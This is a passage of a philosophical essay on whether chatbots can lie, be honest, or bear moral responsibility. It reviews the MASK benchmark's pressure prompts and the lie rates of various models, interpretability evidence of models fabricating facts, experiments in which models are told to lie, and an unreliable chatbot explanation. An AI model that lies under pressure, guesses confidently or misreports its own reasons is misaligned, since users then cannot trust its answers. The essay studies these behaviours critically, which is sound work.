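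A model's answer to a neutral question can be better evidence of its real view than its other outputs, even though it is also just an output. People judge each other in much the same way. If a pharmacist tells his colleagues and his mother that two medicines clash, and tells only paying customers that they are safe, we conclude that he thinks they clash. We have better evidence about the pharmacist, though, because we can also watch which medicines he takes himself, whereas with a chatbot we usually have only its words.

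Looking inside a model provides another kind of evidence. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, researchers used a program that turns the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each token) into short English descriptions. In one recurring group of cases, the model was inventing facts, and the descriptions identified them as fabrications. This is close to what Rehak says is missing. However, the activations came from an earlier version of the model, and mostly from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the finding doesn't show how often this happens. The program's descriptions could also be wrong.

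### Separating honesty from accuracy

Many tests that developers have presented as tests of honesty mostly measure knowledge. A model that has learned more facts gets a better score, even if it is just as ready to contradict what it has learned. The MASK benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025, measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

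1. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They skip this step when the instructions themselves supply the facts.
2. They give the model a "pressure prompt", which describes a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide.
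3. Another language model works out what each answer implies about the fact, and a program compares the results.

An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and as honest if it agrees with it. The remaining cases are those where the model evaded the question or had no belief. Comparing the neutral answer with the known fact gives a separate score for accuracy. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and sticks to this under pressure, is therefore honest but inaccurate.

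People wrote the pressure prompts by hand to avoid names like "ABC Company" or "John Doe", which make a prompt look like a test. They also avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which might change what the model believes instead of tempting it to say something it doesn't believe. When researchers labelled 150 examples themselves, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

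Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model whose results they show was explicitly honest in more than 46%. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest about what they knew (−0.60).

As a check, after GPT-4o had answered in its role, Ren and colleagues took it out of that role and asked whether its answer was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that the benchmark finds real contradictions, but it's weaker evidence that the model "knew" it was lying, because a model can reread a false statement and recognise it as false, as any informed reader can.

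### Higher scores and what they leave out

The headline MASK score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, so evasive answers raise it, and a model that never gave a straight answer would score 100%. Suppose that out of 100 examples, a model is honest in 50, lies in 20, and evades or has no belief in 30. Its score is 80%, but it is honest in only 50 of the 70 examples (about 71%) where it has a belief and commits to an answer. Evasive answers and cases with no belief are common, making up about 25% to 35% of the total on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard.

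*The MASK Benchmark* also counts lies of omission as evasion, according to its announcement. "Plenty of my customers take both" would presumably count as evasion, because it doesn't state that the medicines are safe. The benchmark would then give the pharmacist the same credit for misleading the customer as for politely declining to answer.

Scores have risen since the first tests, but not for every model. On the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores about 95%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental scores about 56%. For 2026 models, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports 91.7% for Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 lies slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet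 5 but less often than the other models it compared. Anthropic reports these results for its own models, and Opus 5's come from the public part of the benchmark, the part most likely to appear in a model's training data.

Other developers' models vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a more conservative version of the score and finds about 45% for Code World Model, a programming model from Meta, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment based on MASK in which about 83% of models gave in to pressure. Models of similar size and accuracy differed greatly in honesty, which suggests that honesty depends heavily on how developers train them.

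It isn't clear how far a good score carries over to other situations. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as a secret impostor, and finds no significant relationship. GPT-5, for example, had a high honesty score but won about as often as the average model. Twelve models are too few to show much, and deception in such a game isn't clearly dishonest, since every player expects it.

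### Is a contradiction enough for a lie?

An actor who contradicts his own beliefs on stage isn't lying, because he doesn't intend the audience to take his word for it. Ren and colleagues include such an intention in their definition of lying but don't test for it separately. Instead, they try to build it into the situations by choosing ones where someone could plausibly use the model's output to deceive people.

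This works better for some examples than for others. According to Scale Labs, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories directly ask the model to contradict its belief, and about half of the disinformation prompts do. If a user asks for a press statement that he knows is false, the model isn't deceiving him by writing it, and he would be the one lying if he sent it to the newspapers.

In the largest category of Scale Labs' private examples (27%), the instructions give the model certain facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. The pharmacy's chatbot is in a similar position when its instructions promote the shop's own painkiller. This time the user really is deceived if she believes the answer. But if the pharmacy knew about the bleeding risk and wrote the instructions to hide it, the pharmacy has the clearest intention to deceive her, and it has lied through the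 chatbot as a manufacturer can lie through a leaflet.

The chatbot might also have an aim of its own. On a functional account, a system has an aim if it adjusts what it does to bring about a particular result. Saying "safe" every time would be poor evidence of an aim. Suppose instead that the chatbot told most customers "safe", but gave a more plausible story to a customer who mentioned that she was a nurse, and changed the story again when she doubted it. This would be much better evidence that it was trying to make her believe something false. MASK can't provide this kind of evidence because it examines one response at a time.

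### Telling models to lie

People generally take longer to lie than to tell the truth, perhaps because a liar has to think of the truth, hold it back and choose something else to say. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave three models 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. They told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who speaks without regard for whether what he says is true, and counted the tokens in its reasoning.

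| | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers as truth-teller | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| False answers as liar | 96.3% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| True answers as bullshitter | 11.9% | 76.1% | 41.2% |
| Reasoning as truth-teller, compared with liar | 10.3% shorter | 50.9% shorter | 68.0% shorter |
| Reasoning as truth-teller, compared with bullshitter | 9.4% shorter | 51.8% shorter | 75.3% shorter |

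The models reasoned longer when they had to lie, as Morales and colleagues had predicted. Some of the reasoning looks like human lying. GPT-OSS identified D as the correct answer, ruled it out because it had to lie, and settled on A. Qwen considered choosing the most plausible wrong answer to make the lie convincing.

But all three models also reasoned longer as bullshitters than as truth-tellers, and Qwen reasoned longest of all in that role. The researchers had predicted that bullshitters would reason least, since they don't need to keep track of the truth. The extra length may therefore have little to do with lying. A strange role may take more working out, and developers train models to be honest, so any instruction to say false things may conflict with their training. The questions also included an instruction to think carefully, which is hard to do while not caring whether the answer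 is true.

Even if lying does take longer, it's doubtful that these models lied. The experimenters had asked for false answers, knew they would get them, and already had the right ones. Nobody was supposed to believe that A was correct. Someone who gives wrong answers because a psychologist asked for them hasn't lied to the psychologist. The experiment shows that the models can work out a true answer and then deliberately (in a functional sense) give a different one, which is part of what lying requires.

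Spontaneous falsehoods would be better evidence than instructed ones. Morales and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and Bergen (2026) in which models also reasoned longer when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive. But no one can yet tell from reasoning length whether a particular answer is a lie, because the differences are averages over the same questions in different roles, and two of the three models were small.

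### Are chatbots indifferent to the truth?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to avoid it, but a bullshitter only wants to make a certain impression. The pharmacist with the long queue, who says "Yes, you're fine" without checking or caring, comes close to this.

In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea of bullshit to language models. They argued that a model's purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, and that if the text is true, that is incidental. They called speech without concern for the truth "soft" bullshit, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also tries to hide that lack of concern. They thought ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions.

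Rehak rejects this description too. He says that AI systems can't "carelessly talk nonsense", because carelessness requires motives they don't have. He is right that it would be odd to accuse a machine of carelessness as one might accuse the pharmacist. But "soft bullshit" may only describe what the output responds to, and that description could be true of a machine with no motives.

A stronger reply is that developers also train models for correctness, so what is true can affect what the models produce. Results from Morales and colleagues support this reply. When they told their models to be indifferent to the truth, the share of true answers fell from almost 100% to 76%, 41% and 12%. The instruction should have made little difference if the models had already been indifferent.

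If a system can pick out the true answer and reliably gives it when someone sincerely asks, it is misleading to call those answers "indifferent to the truth". Defenders of the bullshit view could reply that the models' accuracy is still a by-product of imitation, because people expect a truth-teller's answers to be true, so the instructions only changed which text was plausible. That may be how the models work, but the description would still be misleading.

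The description fits better when a model doesn't know the answer and gives one anyway. Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. On a test of factual knowledge without web access, its accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor's, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher, apparently because it declined to answer less often. A model that guesses confidently is not being sincere about its grounds, in Moran's sense, and MASK wouldn't detect this if the model gave the same guess under pressure.

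### What developers ask of their models

Developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and *Claude's Constitution Is an Excellent Guide for Humans Too* quotes its main rule on honesty. Honesty isn't formally one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic wants it "to function as something quite similar to one", and wants Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone.

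Claude's constitution sets a stricter standard than ordinary human custom, because it rules out white lies, such as telling a friend that you love a present you dislike. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi says he appreciates people with similar codes but understands that many good people tell white lies more freely. The constitution exempts what it calls performative assertions, which nobody takes as the speaker's own view, as when Claude plays a character or argues as devil's advocate.

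Under this rule, a chatbot couldn't tell the widow that collecting the heart medicine a day earlier would have made no difference if its best information was that it probably would have helped. It could offer a truthful alternative of the kind Bok recommends, but not to make her believe that the delay didn't matter, because that would be active deception.

A utilitarian could have a good reason to hold a chatbot to a stricter rule than a pharmacist. The pharmacist tells one comforting lie to one widow, and the chance that she will find out may be small. A developer has to choose a policy for a very large number of conversations. Suppose each kind lie has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming to light. The chance that none of 10,000 such lies does so is

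$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about 1 in 20,000. The policy will almost certainly become known, and after that even a true reassurance from the chatbot will comfort nobody. John Stuart Mill's argument from trust, which was weak in the widow's case, is therefore much stronger here.

OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, says in its 2025 versions that by default a model should not mislead users, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The rule on withholding information is stricter than human custom usually is, since a shop assistant doesn't normally have to mention that the shop next door is cheaper. It also covers deception by omission, which MASK doesn't measure.

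A developer's rules are evidence of what it wants from a model, but they don't establish how the model behaves. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. The confident guesses reported in the system card for Opus 5 are one such departure.

### Honest behaviour without credit

In his *Groundwork* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer, even a child, the same fair price because this is good for business. His customers get honest service, but Kant gives him no moral credit for it, because he charges fairly out of self-interest and not because it is right.

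A chatbot could be honest in its behaviour in a similar way. Its answers would match those it gives under neutral questioning and stay the same under pressure, and it wouldn't mislead anyone with carefully chosen truths or confident guesses. None of this seems to require consciousness or a good will. Present models achieve it only in part, but Rehak doesn't show that it is impossible.

To deserve credit, the chatbot would also have to be honest for the right reasons. For Bernard Williams, an honest person values telling the truth for its own sake. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports raising Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activations while it produced its answers. It would be strange to give the model credit for the increase, since the researchers caused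 it.

But parents also make their children honest, and people still praise the children. So knowing that someone else caused a disposition doesn't settle who deserves credit for it. It seems to matter more that a child can grow up to understand why honesty matters, and then tell the truth for that reason when lying would be easier.

Ren and colleagues have some evidence on whether models are at all like this. They asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet with the cash intact and falsifying a financial report. The models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes also lied less often on MASK, with a correlation of −0.52 or stronger, depending on how the researchers counted examples without a consistent belief. One would expect this if the models' honesty came from something like valuing honesty. But the stated preferences are outputs too, and the same training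 could have produced both the preferences and the honest answers without the preferences explaining the answers.

Anthropic aims for more than honest behaviour. *Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", and it lists honesty as part of Claude's ethics. If Anthropic succeeded, Claude would deserve credit for telling the truth. But a virtuous agent and a system that merely behaved like one would get the same score on tests like MASK, so a high score can't show that Anthropic has succeeded.

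A customer can decide whether to rely on a pharmacy's chatbot without settling whether a machine can lie or be honest. She needs to know whether it will still tell her about a painkiller's bleeding risk when the pharmacy wants to sell her the drug.

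## Can a machine be morally responsible for what it says?

When the customer gets home from hospital, she tells the pharmacy's chatbot that its advice nearly killed her, and it produces a long apology. If a pharmacist had given her the same wrong answer, she could reasonably be angry with him, and later forgive him or refuse to. Being angry with the chatbot may make no more sense than being angry with a leaflet.

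Whether a chatbot can be to blame is a different question from whether anyone can wrong it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and be responsible for one's actions, from moral status, which something has if others can harm it or ought to consider it for its own sake. A newborn baby, for example, has moral status but can't be to blame for anything.

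### Control, knowledge and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that most accounts of moral responsibility describe humans whose actions have clear and direct consequences. Philosophers commonly hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they controlled it, knew enough about it, and could respond to reasons for and against it.

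John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give one of the best-known accounts of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They imagine a learner who steers a driving-school car to the right. The instructor also has controls, and would have turned the car right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else. The learner couldn't have made the car go another way, but she can still be to blame for where it went because she steered it.

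For Fischer and Ravizza, a chatbot isn't excused just because its settings and the customer's question determined its answer. Responsibility depends on the kind of process that produced the answer. Through that process, the agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand, and a good enough reason must be able to change what the agent does. A hand tremor fails this requirement because the hand would shake whatever reasons there were to keep it still.

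Someone could test whether a chatbot responds to reasons by asking the painkiller question in many versions. Some versions would change a fact that matters, such as whether the customer takes a blood thinner, and others would change only the wording. A chatbot that responds to reasons should change its answer when the facts change but not when only the wording does. It might pass this test on painkillers and fail it on children's doses, which would mean it responds to reasons on some subjects and not others.

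*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) provides some evidence about moral reasons. People and language models rated how responsible a patient was for a harmful habit, such as smoking, and for its consequences, such as disease. The human and model ratings for the habit did not differ significantly. For the consequences, models that reason before answering gave ratings close to the human ones, while other models held patients less responsible. All the models held patients less responsible if they had given up the habit, mainly for the consequences. This makes sense, because giving up smoking doesn't change the fact that someone smoked.

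But the models would not act on these judgements in decisions about healthcare. They seem to recognise a reason without responding to it, which would count against them on Fischer and Ravizza's account. A doctor, however, can think a patient brought on his own illness and still think it wrong to treat him worse for it. The models may likewise be responding to a different moral reason when they refuse.

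Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the agent's own. People usually make it their own as they grow up, by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame. A chatbot can write "That was my mistake," but it is much harder to show that it sees itself this way.

Whether a chatbot has the relevant information varies from case to case, as it does with people. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, requires an agent to have, or have reasonable access to, the information it needs to judge its options morally. If the customer mentioned her blood thinner and the pharmacy had connected the chatbot to a database of drug interactions, the chatbot had access to that information. If she never mentioned it, even a pharmacist might have some excuse, though he should probably have asked.

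### Resentment and the objective attitude

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through people's reactions to one another. He argued that resentment and gratitude respond to the good will, ill will or indifference people show in their actions. Mason's *Attitudes, Reactive* (2013) gives the example of someone who steps on your toe on a crowded bus. You might understandably be angry, but your anger will probably fade if you find out that somebody pushed them.

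Besides excuses, such as having been pushed, Strawson discussed people whom it makes no sense to resent, or to resent fully, because of who or how they are. The Open University's guide to the essay mentions a child and an addict. Others take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards such people, treating them as people to manage, cure or train. You can fight or negotiate with someone while taking this attitude, but you can't really quarrel or reason with them.

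Developers and operators deal with a faulty chatbot in much this way. They retrain it, change its instructions or withdraw it. The customer may resent the chatbot, but people sometimes resent a printer too, and their resentment doesn't show that the printer deserves it.

A chatbot doesn't fit neatly among Strawson's cases, because people can argue with it. It will defend its answer, take account of an objection and withdraw what it said. But resentment also involves a demand that the other person show you proper regard. The pharmacist with a long queue who says "Yes, you're fine" without checking shows how little the customer's safety matters to him, and this is what she resents. If nothing matters to the chatbot, its wrong answer doesn't show a lack of regard for her, any more than a wrong reading on a thermometer would. (Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that a speaker have something to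 lose reflects a similar thought about assertion.)

### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible for anything. His argument uses the philosophical term "intentionality", which means being about something. A woman who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog, and the thought means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's display is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so when it is wrong the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. He then argues as follows:

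1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard their actions as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
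5. Such models are therefore not fitting targets of praise or blame.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has committed himself to a course of action that he can answer for. The second premise draws on promising, since someone who intends to keep a promise understands that she has bound herself and can recognise later whether she kept it. The third premise explains what Keshet means by free will, though the conclusion would follow without it. He thinks a free action must be the agent's own and done for reasons, but need not be unpredictable.

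The fourth premise is the most disputable. The software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so if a hundred customers ask the painkiller question, about seventy answers might begin with "Yes" and about twenty with "No". Keshet is surely right that a random draw isn't a decision, even though the variation can look like a speaker deciding differently for different customers. If a pharmacist rolled a die to choose his answer, we would blame him for rolling it rather than for the result.

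But the point about sampling does little to support his argument. The pharmacy could set the software to always pick the most probable token, and then every customer would get "Yes". The choice of token would no longer be random, but one could still ask whether the calculation that made "Yes" more probable than "No" responded to reasons.

Keshet thinks it didn't, because training fits a model to statistical regularities in language rather than to meaning or truth. He draws on John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything in themselves. Models that also process images or sound still tend to rely mostly on text, so he thinks their meaning is derived too. He also doesn't think that models deliberate when they write out their reasoning. They may generate several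 answers and select one by its likelihood, its consistency or an outside score, but they don't recognise any of them as supported by a reason.

His account of training leaves out the later stages, in which developers can reward correct answers. Those rewards make the model's answers reflect more than the way people usually write, but they don't give the model any commitments.

A bigger difficulty is that a mechanical description doesn't rule out reasons. Rehak's argument about lying faced the same problem. A description of the pharmacist's brain wouldn't mention any reasons either, but he may still have had one. Keshet could reply that we know from our own experience that people act for reasons. But then this knowledge would separate people from models, and the details of how a model computes its output would add little to the argument.

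It is also doubtful that responsibility needs intrinsic intentionality. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, but he doesn't say which physical features would produce it, so we can't easily check whether a model has them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that anything has it. He believed that human thoughts get their meaning from the purposes for which natural selection shaped our brains, much as an artefact's states get theirs from its designers. If Dennett is right, the second premise implies that nobody is morally responsible, including humans.

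Keshet's claim that a model's computations involve no self-reference is too strong as well. Fenoglio collects several findings against it. Models trained to behave in a particular way can describe that behaviour when asked. Some can partly recognise text they wrote earlier. In one experiment, a researcher planted the representation of a concept among a model's internal activations, and the model could sometimes report it, though unreliably. Fenoglio doesn't think any of this amounts to taking on a commitment. A car that displays "engine fault" also reports correctly on itself, but nobody can hold the car to a commitment.

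In an appendix, Keshet replies to four objections. One comes from Dennett, who held that if treating something as having beliefs reliably predicts what it does, it has them. Keshet replies that we can learn how to predict a system this way without learning what it is. Another comes from functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles. Keshet replies that having the same inputs and outputs as a person doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, and the rest of his reply repeats the premise they reject.

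The third objection is that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it, as long as the process behind it responds to reasons. Keshet agrees, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. This reply assumes that a process can't be both statistical and responsive to reasons. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, whether a process responds to reasons depends on what it does when the reasons change. Their other requirement, that the process be the agent's own, supports Keshet's position better.

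His last reply is more persuasive. A model can produce sophisticated moral arguments, but it may claim in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either claim as binding. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Haas and colleagues raise a similar problem in a proposal for measuring moral competence, which is that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives rather than one stable standpoint. People contradict themselves too, but a friend can remind someone a week later of what he said, and he then has to defend it or give it up. A chatbot may resolve a contradiction when a user points it out, but that resolution doesn't bind it in its next conversation.

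### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, try to describe the moral role of machines without settling whether they have minds. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. They call such an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility.

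Suppose a security camera films two carers on a hospital ward, one human and one machine. One cures a patient and the other kills a patient. If nothing on the film shows which carer is the machine, Floridi and Sanders think we should count both as moral agents. They stress that the answer depends on how much detail we use to describe a system, and a more detailed description might reveal a difference.

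A basic chatbot meets some of their conditions better than others. It responds to questions but does nothing until somebody asks one, and the numbers inside the model stay the same from one customer to the next. It looks more adaptable if the developer's retraining counts as part of the system.

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. A machine is accountable, in their sense, if it is the source of something good or evil. To be responsible, it would also need the right mental states. They compare a machine that is only accountable to a search-and-rescue dog, which can save a life without deserving moral praise, and they agree that blaming a piece of software would be ridiculous. People can instead decide how many mistakes to tolerate. A pharmacy might require its chatbot to give no more than one dangerous answer in 100,000. If it gave more, the pharmacy could repair,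 disconnect or delete it.

"Accountable" is misleading here because it suggests that one can ask the machine for an account. A machine could be accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense and be unable to explain or justify anything. So they think that machines can be moral agents, but not that the customer can fittingly blame one. Their idea is still useful to someone investigating where a wrong answer came from, as long as nobody takes finding the source to mean that the people behind the machine did nothing wrong.

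### Could a chatbot be responsible in the way a company is?

List makes a bolder comparison. He thinks that well-organised groups, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right because they have states that represent how things are, goals, and the ability to act on both. A group can even make a statement that none of its members believes. Suppose, in an invented example, that a manufacturer calls two medicines safe together if three things are true, and that a committee votes on each of them:

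| | The trials were large enough | The trials found no bleeding | The leaflet gives the same dose as the trials | Safe together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the company's rule |

Each vote passes by two to one, so the leaflet says "safe together", even though every member thinks that claim is wrong. List draws on mathematical results showing that, in general, a group's view on a question can't be worked out from its members' views on that question alone.

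He had already argued in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that some groups can bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to their members' responsibility. One of his examples in the later paper is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but nobody bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for. List thinks the company itself should have borne some. (Harms for which nobody seems fully to blame need a discussion of their own.)

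Wanting someone to blame is not a good reason to call something responsible. List points out that a hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does, even when no human is responsible either. He thinks a responsible agent needs control, knowledge, and the capacity to judge its options morally and respond appropriately to those judgements. Companies can have this capacity because they have ethics committees and compliance departments, and because people can challenge their decisions with moral reasons. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such organisations "conversable". List sees no reason why an electronic system couldn't be conversable too.

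He conceded in 2021 that existing systems fell short. Chatbots have since become much easier to reason with. If the customer tells the pharmacy's chatbot that it should have asked about her other medicines, it will probably agree and explain why. But it can then give the next customer the same wrong answer, whereas a company that accepts this criticism can reprint its leaflets.

Someone might also object that companies respond to moral reasons only because their staff do. List replies that it doesn't matter how an organisation comes to be conversable, as long as it is. This seems hasty, because the members of the leaflet committee can notice that none of them believes what the company is about to print, and feel that they ought to stop it. A chatbot has no members who could do this. The comparison with companies therefore shows that a responsible agent needn't be a single human being, but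 not that it could have no human members.

List suggests that regulators should let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or people take on that responsibility in full. Developers could write moral rules into a system, but it is extremely hard to write rules that cover everything. They could instead train it on examples of good decisions, but its reliability would then be harder to check in advance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, given these difficulties and that there are other ways to check a system's quality.

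List's view is functionalist. Fenoglio also describes views of this kind, on which an AI system could be a moral agent if its parts were organised in a complex enough way to support rationality and moral judgement. A functionalist can still deny that present chatbots qualify. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that these chatbots lack moral competence if such competence requires motivation and concern for others as well as the ability to evaluate.

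### Suffering, caring and lasting

Some philosophers think that a responsible agent has to be able to suffer. They argue that you can't understand what is wrong with hurting someone unless you know what it is like to be hurt. A machine that had never felt anything might have "don't cause pain" on a weighted list of rules, but it wouldn't understand why the rule was there. The pharmacist has probably never had internal bleeding, but he has been ill and frightened, so he can imagine it. It isn't clear how much of this understanding blame requires. The few people born unable to feel physical pain can still be to blame for causing it, but they can suffer in other ways, so their case doesn't show that something with no feelings could be to blame.

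Another argument is that blame is pointless unless its target can feel guilt or shame. But people blame the dead, who can no longer feel guilt or shame, so this argument seems to rest on confusing blame with punishment.

It is harder to see how an agent could be responsible if it couldn't care about anything. On Strawson's view, the customer's resentment responds to how much the other person cared about her safety. A functionalist might say that a chatbot cares about her safety if it keeps protecting her even when this conflicts with, say, an instruction to sell the pharmacy's own painkiller. Others will say that such a chatbot only behaves as if it cared, because caring requires feeling. Both sides can still accept that a responsible agent must be able to care.

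It is also unclear what would bear the responsibility. The customer's conversation ended when she closed the page. Many other companies may be using the model that answered her, and the pharmacy might replace it next month but keep the chatbot's name. John Locke held, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, that people are answerable only for past actions they can be conscious of as their own, but this seems too strict. If the pharmacist had an accident and forgot the day he gave the wrong advice, his colleagues could show him the record, and he could then apologise, help to put things right and check more carefully in future.

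The pharmacist can still learn from the mistake he has forgotten, but a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh keeps whatever disposition led to its mistake. The pharmacy could make some corrections last by saving notes from earlier conversations and giving them to the chatbot before new questions. That would make the chatbot a little more like the pharmacist, especially if it decided for itself which criticisms to record and acted on them consistently.

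### What is a chatbot's apology worth?

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) reports an exchange in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer it had given "the other day" had led to a $130 loss. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this was and wanted to help make things right, and it asked what the topic had been. It apologised without having any information about the answer or checking that it had given one.

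Magnus and colleagues compare chatbot apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, an ideal with twelve features. Someone who makes such an apology acknowledges the facts, accepts blame that is their own, feels appropriate emotions such as guilt, and commits to not doing the same thing again. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers waiting has hardly any of these features. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) calls scripted apologies like this "rote", and observes that a chatbot's apologies can look more like empathic or explanatory ones because they include details of what went wrong. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apologies carry no more weight than the bank's recording, because the chatbot feels no sorrow or guilt.

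Smith's features describe an ideal apology, so a person's apology can be genuine without having all of them. Magnus and colleagues therefore give further reasons why a chatbot can't apologise at all. They argue that apologising, like delivering a verdict, is an act that requires the right standing as well as the right words. It also requires thoughts about oneself. A chatbot learns to produce "I'm sorry" from other people's sentences, but hearing someone else say "I am angry" doesn't give you the thought that you are angry.

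They also consider whether users could treat the output as a pretend apology, much as Mallory thinks they treat chatbot statements as pretend assertions. Pretend assertions can be useful. If a friend tells you to look up from Orion's belt, you can find the right part of the sky without believing in a giant hunter. But if you pretend that a chatbot has apologised, you learn nothing about the world and only add to a story about the chatbot.

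This is right about apologies, but a retraction doesn't require anyone to be sorry. If the chatbot tells the customer that the two medicines are not safe together after all, she learns something important. The device with the green light could do the same by showing a red one. But the retraction reaches only her. Other customers who got the same wrong answer will go on believing it unless the pharmacy keeps records and contacts them.

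According to *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on the subject, an AI system can apologise only if it can identify its fault, explain what happened and change its future behaviour. But chatbots' explanations can be unreliable. In another exchange that Magnus and colleagues quote, a Llama model said it couldn't provide links because they might breach copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected, it withdrew this explanation and said its training data contained no web addresses.

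Changing future behaviour is harder still for a chatbot with no lasting memory. Suppose it answers 3% of questions about blood thinners wrongly. After it apologises to one customer, the next still has a 3% chance of getting a wrong answer. A pharmacist's sincere apology is some evidence that he will check next time, but this chatbot's apology is not. If it writes "I'll make sure this doesn't happen again," it is making a promise it cannot keep. It would be more honest to tell the customer that it can't prevent a repeat and explain how to report the mistake to the pharmacy.

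A chatbot's apology may still make people trust it more. Magnus and colleagues cite research suggesting that users prefer chatbot apologies that include sympathy and an explanation, and another paper that treats apologies as a way to keep customers' trust after something goes wrong. A company could therefore win back trust without fixing the problem.

The chatbot's apology doesn't count as the pharmacy's either. The pharmacy can assert something through its chatbot without anyone there knowing, but nobody can regret a harm they haven't heard about. If a manager reads the customer's complaint, gets the developer to fix the problem and writes to her, the pharmacy has apologised, and it wouldn't matter much if a chatbot had drafted the letter.

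### Never, not yet or partly

Even Keshet's argument leaves open whether a machine could be responsible, because it covers only systems that learn to predict tokens and generate their answers by sampling. A different kind of machine might be able to make the commitments he requires. Fenoglio also leaves the possibility open, since he doesn't settle what position future institutions could give an AI system. To show that no machine could ever be responsible, someone would have to show, for example, that responsibility requires consciousness and that only living things can be conscious. Philosophers still dispute both claims.

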